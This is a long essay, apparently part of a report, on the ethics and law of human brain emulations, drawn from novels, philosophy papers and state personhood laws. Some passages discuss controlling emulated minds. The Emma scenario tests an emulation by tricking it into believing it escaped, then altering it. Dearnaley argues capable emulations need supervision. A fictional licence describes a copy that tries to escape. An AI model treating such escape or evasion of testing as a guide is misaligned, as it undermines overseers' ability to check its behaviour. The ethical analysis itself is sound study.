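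The first scientist in the novel to copy himself reruns his Copy even though it begs to be let out. He reasons that repeating exactly the same run can't cause any more distress. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests this idea with a case in which the operators of 100 identical simulations, all running perfectly in step, are short of money and could shut down all but one. If repeats count for nothing, shutting down the other 99 harms nobody, but running 100 identical happy lives is also no better than running one. Neuroscience can't settle whether repeats count. The scientist's reasoning wouldn't excuse Durham's reruns in any case, because Durham changed something each time.

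In his most famous experiment, Durham computes a Copy's mental states out of order, and the Copy notices nothing. *Dust*, a critique of the novel, objects that nobody could calculate later states without first calculating the earlier ones. In *The Dust Theory*, Egan agrees that this is almost certainly right. He used the scene because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea that the order of the states makes no difference to experience. He also accepts that the experiments prove nothing, since the equations determine what the Copy will report.

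He has a more serious regret about another part of the book, in which characters let intelligent life evolve inside a computer. He now thinks anyone who did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would suffer and die along the way. His objection also applies to Sotala's idea of testing millions of altered copies and deleting the failures.

### Who controls the speed

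In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, the richest Copies, or emulated people, own their computers and run 17 times slower than a living person. Poorer Copies rent processing power on a world market and run 67 times slower than a living person. When a weather-control project outbids everyone, some Copies stop for ten hours. They don't feel the gap, but it frightens one of them into looking for a safer place to run. Another character, Durham, warns a wealthy Copy that governments might eventually ban Copies if the same computers could save tens of thousands of people from storms and droughts.

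Slow Copies also lose touch with their families. Most relatives send videos instead of visiting, because an afternoon with a Copy would take up half a week of the relatives' time.

In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a police officer sets the copy of a murder suspect's mind to experience 1,000 years a minute and leaves it running over Christmas, alone in a cabin with the same song playing.

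| | Speed compared with a living person | Time experienced in one outside hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human-scale model run in 2024 | 1/120 | 30 seconds |
| Poorer Copies, *Permutation City* | 1/67 | 54 seconds |
| Rich Copies, *Permutation City* | 1/17 | 3.5 minutes |
| Estimate for 20,000 GPUs | up to 5 | 5 hours |
| Estimated limit for a larger cluster | perhaps 100 | 4 days |
| The prisoner in "White Christmas" | 526 million | 60,000 years |

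Egan's speeds look realistic, but the prisoner runs about five million times faster than the highest estimate. At $70 million for each subjective year, every real-time minute of his punishment would cost $70 billion. A slower version would not need hardware that fast. At 100 times human speed, a weekend of isolation would feel like more than six months, long enough to do a person serious harm.

The episode's copying method is also doubtful. A small implant called a cookie sits under someone's skin for about a week and learns how that person thinks. A device that only watched a brain for a week would miss most memories that didn't come up during that time. Yet the suspect's copy remembers a crime from years before and confesses to it. The plot depends on that confession, which the police use against the original.

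The copy remembers the crime, so it arguably shares the guilt. But the original will be punished for the same crime, and the copy's sentence is far longer than any court would give him. The copy's sentence can't deter other criminals either, since the public doesn't know about it.

### Copies that come home and copies that don't

Unlike the prisoner, who has no future to look forward to, the duplicates in David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002) may have one. People imprint their minds on clay bodies called dittos, which last a day and then fall apart. Before a ditto falls apart, its owner can "inload" its memories, even if it was shot or drowned. In SFFWorld's *Interview with David Brin*, Brin explained that most stories about life extension add years to the end of a life, and that he preferred "more life in parallel".

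A ditto is a spur, Hanson's short-lived working copy, without the spur's main drawback, because what it learns can survive, which gives it a reason to do its job and come home. However, Horton (2024), in *Kiln People, by David Brin*, notes that people use most dittos for drudgery and usually don't bother to take back the memories. The dittos with the worst jobs therefore have the least reason to obey. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Kiln People*, one cheap copy made for errands goes off on its own.

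When Brin described the idea to his fellow novelist Gregory Benford, Benford said that his copy would refuse to work and go to the beach. Brin was astonished. In Recursor.tv's *The Constraints of Story*, he said that his copy would do the work, knowing that this freed the original to do something else. Both were predicting what they would do, but people may not know this about themselves, as Durham didn't. An employer choosing whom to copy would want to test how each candidate would behave.

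Brin's novel assumes that copies that parted a day ago should be the easiest to merge, which has some support. Nobody knows how much a brain could absorb this way. Someone who sent out three dittos a day and took back all their memories would gain four days of experience every day, or 160 years' worth in 40 years. The novel's other assumptions serve the plot, such as minds being "standing waves" that pass between flesh and clay without anyone having to match up neurons.

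In a mailing-list review, Finney (2002) noted that the book raises the question of which beings deserve human rights. A ditto wakes with its owner's mind and dies the same day, so a society that gave dittos ordinary rights could hardly allow people to make them.

Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels began in 2016 with *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*. A religious government revives a frozen software engineer, Bob Johansson, as the computer mind of a space probe and treats him as its property. He escapes its control by leaving the solar system, then builds more probes and copies himself into them. The copies keep in touch but never merge. They take different names, and some differ noticeably in temperament as soon as they wake.

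Such immediate differences help readers tell the Bobs apart but are hard to explain, because an accurate copy would start with the same synaptic strengths and brain chemistry as the original. If a copy woke up grumpier than the original, engineers should first suspect a copying error.

Slow drift is much more plausible. The Bobs spend decades or centuries in different star systems, copies make further copies, and in *Heaven's River* (2020) their disagreements lead to a civil war. Nobody knows how fast real copies would drift, but drift on that scale would be a problem for Hanson's clans, whose members are supposed to trust one another. Shulman would replace the copies before they changed that much. The Bobs would regard that as murder, and they could prevent it because they control their own hardware.

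### Backup as a privilege

In Richard K. Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), nearly everyone has a "stack", an implant at the top of the spine that records the mind. If the body dies, technicians can put the stack into another one, if someone pays. If the stack is destroyed too, most people are dead for good. The billionaire Laurens Bancroft, however, transmits a backup to a distant store every 48 hours. When someone destroys his stack, he comes back in a cloned body with no memory of his last two days, and hires a detective to find out what happened.

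Transmitting the backup would be the easy part, since sending a 4-petabyte state in 48 hours takes about 185 gigabits a second, less than a fifth of the one-terabit link assumed earlier. Storage at about $1 million a year would make such a backup a luxury today, as it is in the novel. But the plot requires an implant that constantly reads the strengths of a living brain's synapses, and no implant can read them at all. It also requires technicians to write a mind into a stranger's brain. Because that brain's neurons don't correspond to the original's, the technicians would in effect have to rebuild it. Running the mind on a computer, as an emulation, would avoid the rebuilding.

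Morgan also uses storage as a prison. Convicts spend decades switched off while other people rent or buy their bodies. This is the reverse of the punishment in "White Christmas", because the prisoner experiences none of the sentence but loses everyone who grows old in the meantime. Prison storage is cheap and keeps offenders off the streets, but it gives them no time to reflect or change, so they wake up as dangerous as before.

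Catholics in the novel refuse revival on religious grounds, so killers target them, knowing they will never testify. Legislators are debating a law that would let the police revive them as witnesses. A "Do Not Restore" order could put the person who signs it in danger for the same reason. Keeping the order secret could reduce the risk, but then the people responsible for restoring her might not find it in time.

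### A licence written by the upload

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, by the pseudonymous writer DataPacRat, reverses the situation in "Lena" by letting the upload set the terms. It is written as a user guide from 2040. LoadBear died in 2028, and technicians scanned his frozen brain nine years later. His running copies now offer his original snapshot free to anyone who accepts a licence.

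Users may charge a copy for its running costs only if it has a reasonable chance of paying off the debt, and otherwise they must free it. They may not torture it, and they must give it uncensored contact with at least one of seven outside bodies, including the government of Canada and a network run by other LoadBears. Editing a copy or returning it to an earlier state normally requires its consent, and consent given while drunk doesn't count. A user may slow a copy down. A user who no longer wants a copy should pause it and store its current state, or pass the file to someone who will.

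LoadBear offers all this because he wants at least one copy to survive indefinitely. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, a single copy with no backup has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. With three copies, and any lost ones replaced at the end of each year, the chance that at least one always survives is 99.99 per cent. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* shows that the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time to leave some chance of surviving for ever, which means adding about the same number each time the period becomes ten times longer. These results assume that the risks to each copy are independent, but a worldwide ban on emulations, which the guide lists among the dangers, could destroy every copy at once.

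Research supports the guide's claim that nobody can edit a particular belief or memory directly, but it doesn't settle the prices. DataPacRat got his price of $1.60 for an hour of LoadBear's work by extending past trends in computing; today's estimate is $8,000 to $40,000. He borrowed the snapshot's size, 100 petabytes, from another fictional world as a placeholder, and it is at least 20 times the present estimate. The story also depends on a brain frozen without fixatives keeping enough detail. In the guide, software fills the gaps using LoadBear's personal records, but those would hold far too little information to replace lost wiring.

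Even this licence doesn't fully solve Acevedo's problem. The snapshot ends with LoadBear's death, before the licence existed, so each new copy wakes up bound by terms that other copies agreed to. The new copy learns about his situation from a script. He is expected to co-operate because a reputation for keeping promises will make people more willing to run him, and because the user could delete him if he refuses.

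If a user cuts off outside contact, LoadBear considers himself free, stops co-operating and tries to escape. But a dishonest user could get around the terms by faking the contact, or by restarting the snapshot until one copy believed the lie. In 2040, 2,387 copies are running and another 182 have failed to report on schedule. Police raids on a human trafficking ring have recovered 20 more, damaged by attempts to stop them from reporting crimes. The guide warns that anyone who runs LoadBear in secret will eventually have to delete him to keep the secret, and could then face charges of kidnapping, murder or copyright infringement, depending on the local law.

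## Governing emulated minds

A licence like LoadBear's protects a copy only where a court will enforce it. Legislators have not written rules specifically for emulations, but existing rules about corpses, personal data and AI would affect several decisions about an emulated mind.

### Consent to a scan

A laboratory could probably obtain a brain legally today. In the United States, state laws based on the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act let adults leave their bodies to research, and let relatives decide for someone who left no instructions. In England, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent before anyone stores or uses a dead person's tissue for research, and relatives can sometimes give that consent. Neither the state laws nor the English act mentions emulation, so relatives could donate the brain of someone who had never heard of it.

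A stricter rule would require the donor's own written consent to emulation. It would exclude the stored brains of donors who signed only a general form, including some donors who would have wanted to be emulated. Excluding them still seems better than waking people who never agreed.

Consent before the scan may not bind the copies. Suppose Maria agrees that her emulation will work for a laboratory for ten years. If the emulation is a new person, it has promised nothing. If it is Maria, it did make the promise, but American and British courts generally won't force people to carry out a contract to work. They make them pay compensation instead. And if the laboratory starts 100 copies, each of which remembers signing the agreement, it isn't clear whether Maria promised ten years of work in total or ten years from each copy.

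The operator could instead ask each copy for consent after it wakes. An hour's conversation would cost about $8,000. The copy would also need a real alternative, since agreeing to work under threat of being paused forever isn't free consent. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation able to give informed consent shouldn't work without it, but they don't think consent is enough. A single unusually compliant person could agree to almost anything and then be copied many times, creating an enormous exploited underclass.

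A copy also cannot consent to its own creation, because it can consent only once it exists. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, add that we demand stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits somebody else. A surgeon needs more assurance from a person giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Most work that operators want from copies would also mainly benefit others, so it would call for the stronger evidence.

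### Ownership of the file

Existing privacy law protects some of the data behind an emulation better than the finished scan. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws, and both define it as information from measuring nervous system activity. That definition covers electrode recordings made before death but may not cover a scan of fixed tissue, which records structure. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to dead people's data, though member countries may pass their own rules. The Human Tissue Act covers material containing human cells, so it doesn't cover a computer file.

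If the donor were alive, European law could protect her in a way that harms the copy. She could ask the laboratory to erase her personal data, which might include the emulation, though there are exceptions for purposes such as research.

Someone has to control the file, and each candidate has a conflict of interest. A laboratory that owned it could recover the cost of the scan, but would profit most by putting as many copies to work as possible. A donor who owned it could prevent that, but could also delete people who no longer agreed with her. If the copies owned it jointly, any one of them could ruin the others by selling it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting such sales, so that people still have a reason to invest in training and improving digital minds. Independent trustees with a legal duty to the copies would be safer, but slower and more expensive.

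The donor of a template should have the most say over it before anyone runs it. She could refuse to allow any copies, limit their number, or forbid operators to use them in weapons research. After a copy wakes, her instructions should still restrict the operator but not the copy. For example, she could stop an army from starting copies of her as soldiers, but she couldn't forbid a copy to enlist. If she ordered a copy's deletion, as Acevedo wanted to do in "Lena", she would be asking for someone else's death. It is harder to decide who should control secrets, because a copy knows the donor's passwords and what her friends told her in confidence, and has as good a claim to those memories as she does.

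### Permission to run an emulation

The simplest rule would let whoever owns a server run any emulation file on it. Cold Takes warns that people could then force copies to work, experiment on them, and release the files for others to abuse. A government could instead license operators, or ban human emulations until it had rules to protect them.

Licensing would be easiest to enforce while emulations are expensive. A cluster of 20,000 GPUs uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. If one cheap machine could do the same work, inspectors would have to check millions of computers.

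*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) gives a related reason to prefer emulation sooner. Its effects would be more gradual if computers were still slow and expensive. The world's AI chips could now run about 2,000 emulations. If the price of computing halved every two years for 20 years, the same spending would buy 1,024 times as much computing, enough for about two million emulations. A ban on emulations that left chipmakers free to improve their products would therefore make the eventual change more sudden. This is a serious drawback of the global moratorium that Bradley and Saad suggest, although they would keep it only until there was an adequate plan.

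Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people's emulations would exist at the start, though they call this prediction weaker. They think safety depends mainly on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can stop thieves from using their computers, but it could destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. By the figures given earlier, hijacked home computers couldn't run even one emulation, so thieves would have to take over a large data centre.

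Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and free software, provided that people can secure the computers running emulations. Publishing the software would not require publishing the emulated people, since a laboratory could let anyone check its neuron models while keeping every donor's snapshot encrypted.

Bradley and Saad prefer a moratorium but offer milder policies in case it proves unrealistic. One is a tax based on how many signs of moral status a system shows, multiplied by how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status. If both scores range from 0 to 1, the tax on an emulation scoring 0.9 for signs and 0.1 for mistreatment would be the same as the tax on a simpler system scoring 0.1 and 0.9, since both products are 0.09. The tax would reward owners for treating their systems kindly, but also for training an emulation not to complain.

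### Safety and good treatment

Sandberg's rule that an emulation should receive the care owed to the original gives little guidance on how to check that the emulation is safe. Bradley and Saad argue that such checks could be a form of abuse. Their example is Emma, the emulated woman mentioned earlier, whom an imaginary company builds in 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

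Emma begins incoherent and becomes a capable adult only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing. The company then tests whether she would harm people if she were free. The test works only if she believes she is free, so the company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, alter her brain and test her again. They attach fear or stress to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her good behaviour lasts. Finally, the company sells copies of her to consumers, armies and dictatorships.

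Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company wrongs Emma: it creates her for this purpose, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Fixing one wrong often leaves another in place or makes it worse. Keeping backups of discarded versions reduces the destruction but creates more people who can be wronged. Asking for her consent fails because she can't give informed consent to tests that depend on deceiving her. Paying her doesn't make the work fair if she can't quit or spend her wages.

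Giving an emulated person pleasure to compensate for her pain doesn't justify causing it. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's point that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. The company might argue that a crueller rival would otherwise win the race, but companies create that race when they all reason this way.

Some of Emma's story is unrealistic. One stage of testing takes her ten million subjective years but just under two years in the outside world. At 100 times human speed, this would require about 50,000 emulations running at once, and at $70 million for each subjective year it would cost $700 trillion. But deceiving and brainwashing even one person for a month would still be wrong.

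A better objection is that nobody needs to build Emma. The emulation of one well-known adult would start with a conscience and a decades-long record of behavior, so her operators would have much less to correct. They could treat her more like a new employee with access to a bank vault, using background checks and limits she knows about.

This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that human values don't make a person safe for other people. Societies need locks and police even for people of ordinary ability, and power has corrupted many rulers. He expects that emulations who become much more capable than everyone else will need close supervision, perhaps by a well-behaved artificial intelligence. A faulty emulation would also need testing, because the donor's good record would be weak evidence of how the emulation might behave.

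Protecting emulations from cruel owners involves a similar conflict. Bostrom and Shulman want something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to monitor private computers. An inspector looking for hidden torture could end up reading the private thoughts of everyone on the machine. Inspectors would protect privacy better if they checked the owner's logs first and read a mind only when there was evidence of abuse or the emulation asked. But they would then miss abuse by owners who faked their logs.

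### Limits on copying

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) hold that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They propose a test for rules that treat emulations differently: such a rule is easier to defend if we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. For example, a limit on creating emulations is easier to defend because governments would surely limit births if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

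One way to limit copying would be to require anyone who makes a copy to pay a bond in advance to cover the copy's needs. At $350 million a year, a century of running costs would come to $35 billion, so only governments and a few of the richest people could afford to make even one copy. A quota would avoid selling the right to copy, but someone would have to decide who deserved a permit. Without a bond or a quota, copies could exhaust public funds. If a country shared $20 billion a year among a million people, each would get $20,000, and adding a million copies would cut that to $10,000.

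Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to become much cheaper to support than humans, which would strengthen the digital minds' claim to shared money because each dollar would buy them more life. Today they would be more expensive, since $20,000 would run an emulation for half an hour. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* also objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not clearly separate the claims of a single mind that benefits unusually well from resources from the combined claims of a large population. Limiting the number of digital minds would reduce only the combined claims.

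Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that guarantees humans a small share of a vastly richer economy. They suggest that, for ordinary people, even 0.01 per cent of it might be 90 per cent as good as having all of it. But the arrangement would have to last after humans had become a tiny minority.

A quota also needs a rule for counting copies. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether running the same life N times is about N times as valuable as running it once. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs contain twice as much experience. If so, a government that wanted to create as many good lives as possible would scan one happy person and copy her, because one scan is cheaper than many. Anyone who finds that future impoverished might prefer to limit copies per donor rather than total population.

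### Voting by copies

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters would approve a law by 600 votes to 400. If every copy may vote, one opponent could reverse the result by making 201 copies of herself before polling day, which would raise the opposing vote to 601.

On the earlier assumptions, distributing the file would take about three days, and running the copies for an hour would cost $8 million. The copies would also occupy about a tenth of the world's AI chips, so she could hardly run them secretly. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the hour would cost $8,000, less than many local campaigns spend on leaflets. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce reliable supporters of a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of voters.

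| Rule | Result in the town | How to evade it | Whom it can wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | reversed, 601 to 600 | no need to | people who can't afford copies |
| One vote per original, shared by all copies | stays 600 to 400 | coerce copies made from stolen files | copies who have lived separately for years |
| Waiting period before a copy can vote | stays 600 to 400 for now | make the copies years ahead | adults who must obey laws without a vote |
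| At most one copy per person | 600 to 401 if one opponent acts alone | 201 opponents make one copy each | copies made illegally by someone else |

Dearnaley favours one vote per original, shared between the human and all her copies, so that making more copies would not increase her voting power. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule, under which a creator shares voting power with the copies. But suppose a majority leads by 600 votes to 400, and hackers steal the files of 112 people in the majority and force nine copies of each to vote the other way. Each victim would keep only a tenth of a vote, the other 100.8 votes would change sides, and the majority would lose by 499.2 to 500.8. Counting only lawful copies would prevent this, but it would deny a vote to people who exist because of someone else's crime.

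Sharing a vote also becomes less fair as copies diverge. After 30 years, two copies might have different jobs, families and politics, yet each would have half the vote of a neighbour who had never been copied. An emulation grown from a generic brain has no single original, so it might have no vote. If emulations inherit the votes of the dead, as Dearnaley proposes, the first generation to be scanned could keep its political power for centuries.

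A waiting period before voting treats new copies more like children. It needs to count only time spent running, because otherwise a campaigner could register 201 copies, store one snapshot for all of them, and start them on polling day 18 years later. Running the copies for 18 subjective years would cost her about $253 billion at present prices. That would deter nearly anyone, but less so as computing became cheaper. The waiting period would also leave a copy with 50 years of memories unable to vote, just like a baby.

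A cap is easy to evade if enough people co-operate. In the town, 201 of the 400 opponents could make one copy each and win by 601 to 600. If everyone on both sides made a copy, the majority would win by 1,200 to 800, so the result would depend on which side could afford more copies.

A combination would work better than any of these alone. New copies could share their creator's vote for some years and then receive their own, with an annual limit on how many new voters any donor's copies could add. Some adults would still have less than an equal vote, but only for a time. The system would also need to guarantee that registered voters were running on polling day, since an operator could otherwise stop them from voting by pausing them.

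### Editing and speed

Rules about editing could allow any change the emulation agrees to, or could forbid some changes altogether. Agreement is a weak safeguard against edits that make people want to stay edited. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of employers, churches or political movements pressing members to edit themselves to be more loyal, after which the members might never want to reverse the change. Copying adds another danger because an attacker could try arguments or edits on one copy until something worked, then use it on the others.

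A cautious rule would require saving a snapshot of an emulated mind before any major edit and having an independent reviewer compare it with the edited version. Banning personality edits entirely would be simpler, but it would deny treatment to someone whose illness ordinary therapy couldn't help.

Shulman and Bostrom defend designing some new digital minds to support human privileges, partly because a programmer has to choose some preferences and may as well choose good ones. This argument is much weaker for emulations, because the donor's personality is an obvious default and overriding it would conflict with wishes the emulation already had.

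The speed at which emulations run also needs rules. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", such as a right to run fast enough to take part in ordinary society. Someone would have to pay for this. A speed limit might also be needed to stop a rich emulation from thinking for a year while everyone else had only a few days to respond.

Legal deadlines would cause trouble even without any abuse. A month's notice of eviction would give an emulation running at five times human speed 150 subjective days to find a new server, but one running 67 times slower than a person would have less than 11 subjective hours. Bostrom and Shulman also worry that wars and revolutions might come at the usual intervals in subjective time. If one came every 50 subjective years in a society running at 100 times human speed, humans outside would see two a year.

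### Pausing, deletion and storage

A pause with no end date may differ little from death. Cold Takes would let a server's owner stop running an emulated person once the prepaid contract expired. A kinder rule would require the owner to save the person's final state, offer the emulation to other operators, and set a date for reviewing its case.

Emulations may also want to be deleted. A right to stop running is simple to state, but a right to destroy every backup affects other people. If 100 copies rely on the same early snapshot as a backup, one of them shouldn't be able to delete it for all. She could reasonably demand that every backup of her made since she separated from the others be deleted, and that nobody start the shared snapshot in her place.

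Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of today's most advanced AI systems might spend about 0.1 per cent of their budgets on preserving them. For an emulation that costs $350 million a year to run, that would be $350,000, enough to store a 4-petabyte snapshot for about four months at $1 million a year. It would be better to set money aside before the emulation starts. If investments earn 3 per cent a year after inflation, a fund of about $33 million, or roughly five weeks' running costs, would pay for storage indefinitely.

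Without such a fund, the donor's heirs, other copies or the public would have to pay. Heirs might have little interest in a copy they had never met, and other copies might be poor. A public archive holding 10,000 full snapshots would cost $10 billion a year, which would compete with spending on people who were awake. The archive could save money by storing recently separated copies as lists of differences from a common snapshot. Falling storage prices would also help, but running anyone again would still require more money.

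### Writing rules before emulations exist

Several American states have passed laws that could affect emulations. Under Idaho's 2022 law, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Utah did so in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had passed or considered such laws by June 2026, including Oklahoma, whose House voted 94 to 2 in favour.

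State bills to deny AI personhood do not seem to have been aimed at emulations. The sponsor in Oklahoma told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. But Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems nonsentient, defines AI to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". This would probably cover an emulation. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that lawmakers in Idaho and Utah wanted to reserve personhood for *Homo sapiens*. Olson, who thinks people are animals, and philosophers who think people are patterns disagree about whether an emulated woman belongs to that species.

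Under a law like Idaho's, an emulation probably couldn't own property or sue its operator. The text reproduced in *Idaho Legislation* leaves existing companies' legal status intact, so a friendly company might hold money for an emulation, but the company's directors would decide how to spend it. A law that denies emulations personhood could still protect them, as cruelty laws protect animals that aren't legal persons. Denying personhood can also stop owners from avoiding blame. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a proposal that would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. An operator who forced an emulation to commit fraud should be criminally liable.

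The Regulatory Review calls these laws premature and too categorical, because they settle the question permanently while research continues. The same objection applies to laws that would grant full rights now. Nobody knows whether the first human emulation will be sane, how much it will cost, or whether the evidence will suggest that it is conscious, so a detailed voting law written today would rest on guesses. Bostrom and Shulman said in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation, and warned that strict rules in one country could leave its most ethical developers behind.

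They still saw value in working out the ideas early, because a breakthrough could create political pressure for quick decisions. Bradley and Saad add that nobody yet makes money from human emulations, so people can consider the emulations' interests without a financial incentive to dismiss them. Once an industry depends on cheap copies, it will lobby against protecting them. Some harms would also be irreversible, since a government couldn't recall a stolen snapshot once it had spread around the world.

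The best early rules would therefore not depend on settling what an emulation is. A legislature could require written consent to emulation, a log of every copy started, and preservation of human snapshots until a court had considered them. It could also set a date for reviewing the law. These rules would cost money, particularly for storage, and a log of copies would be valuable to thieves. But legislators could repeal the rules if they proved mistaken, and the rules would help prevent the deletion of a person's only snapshot, which is irreversible.
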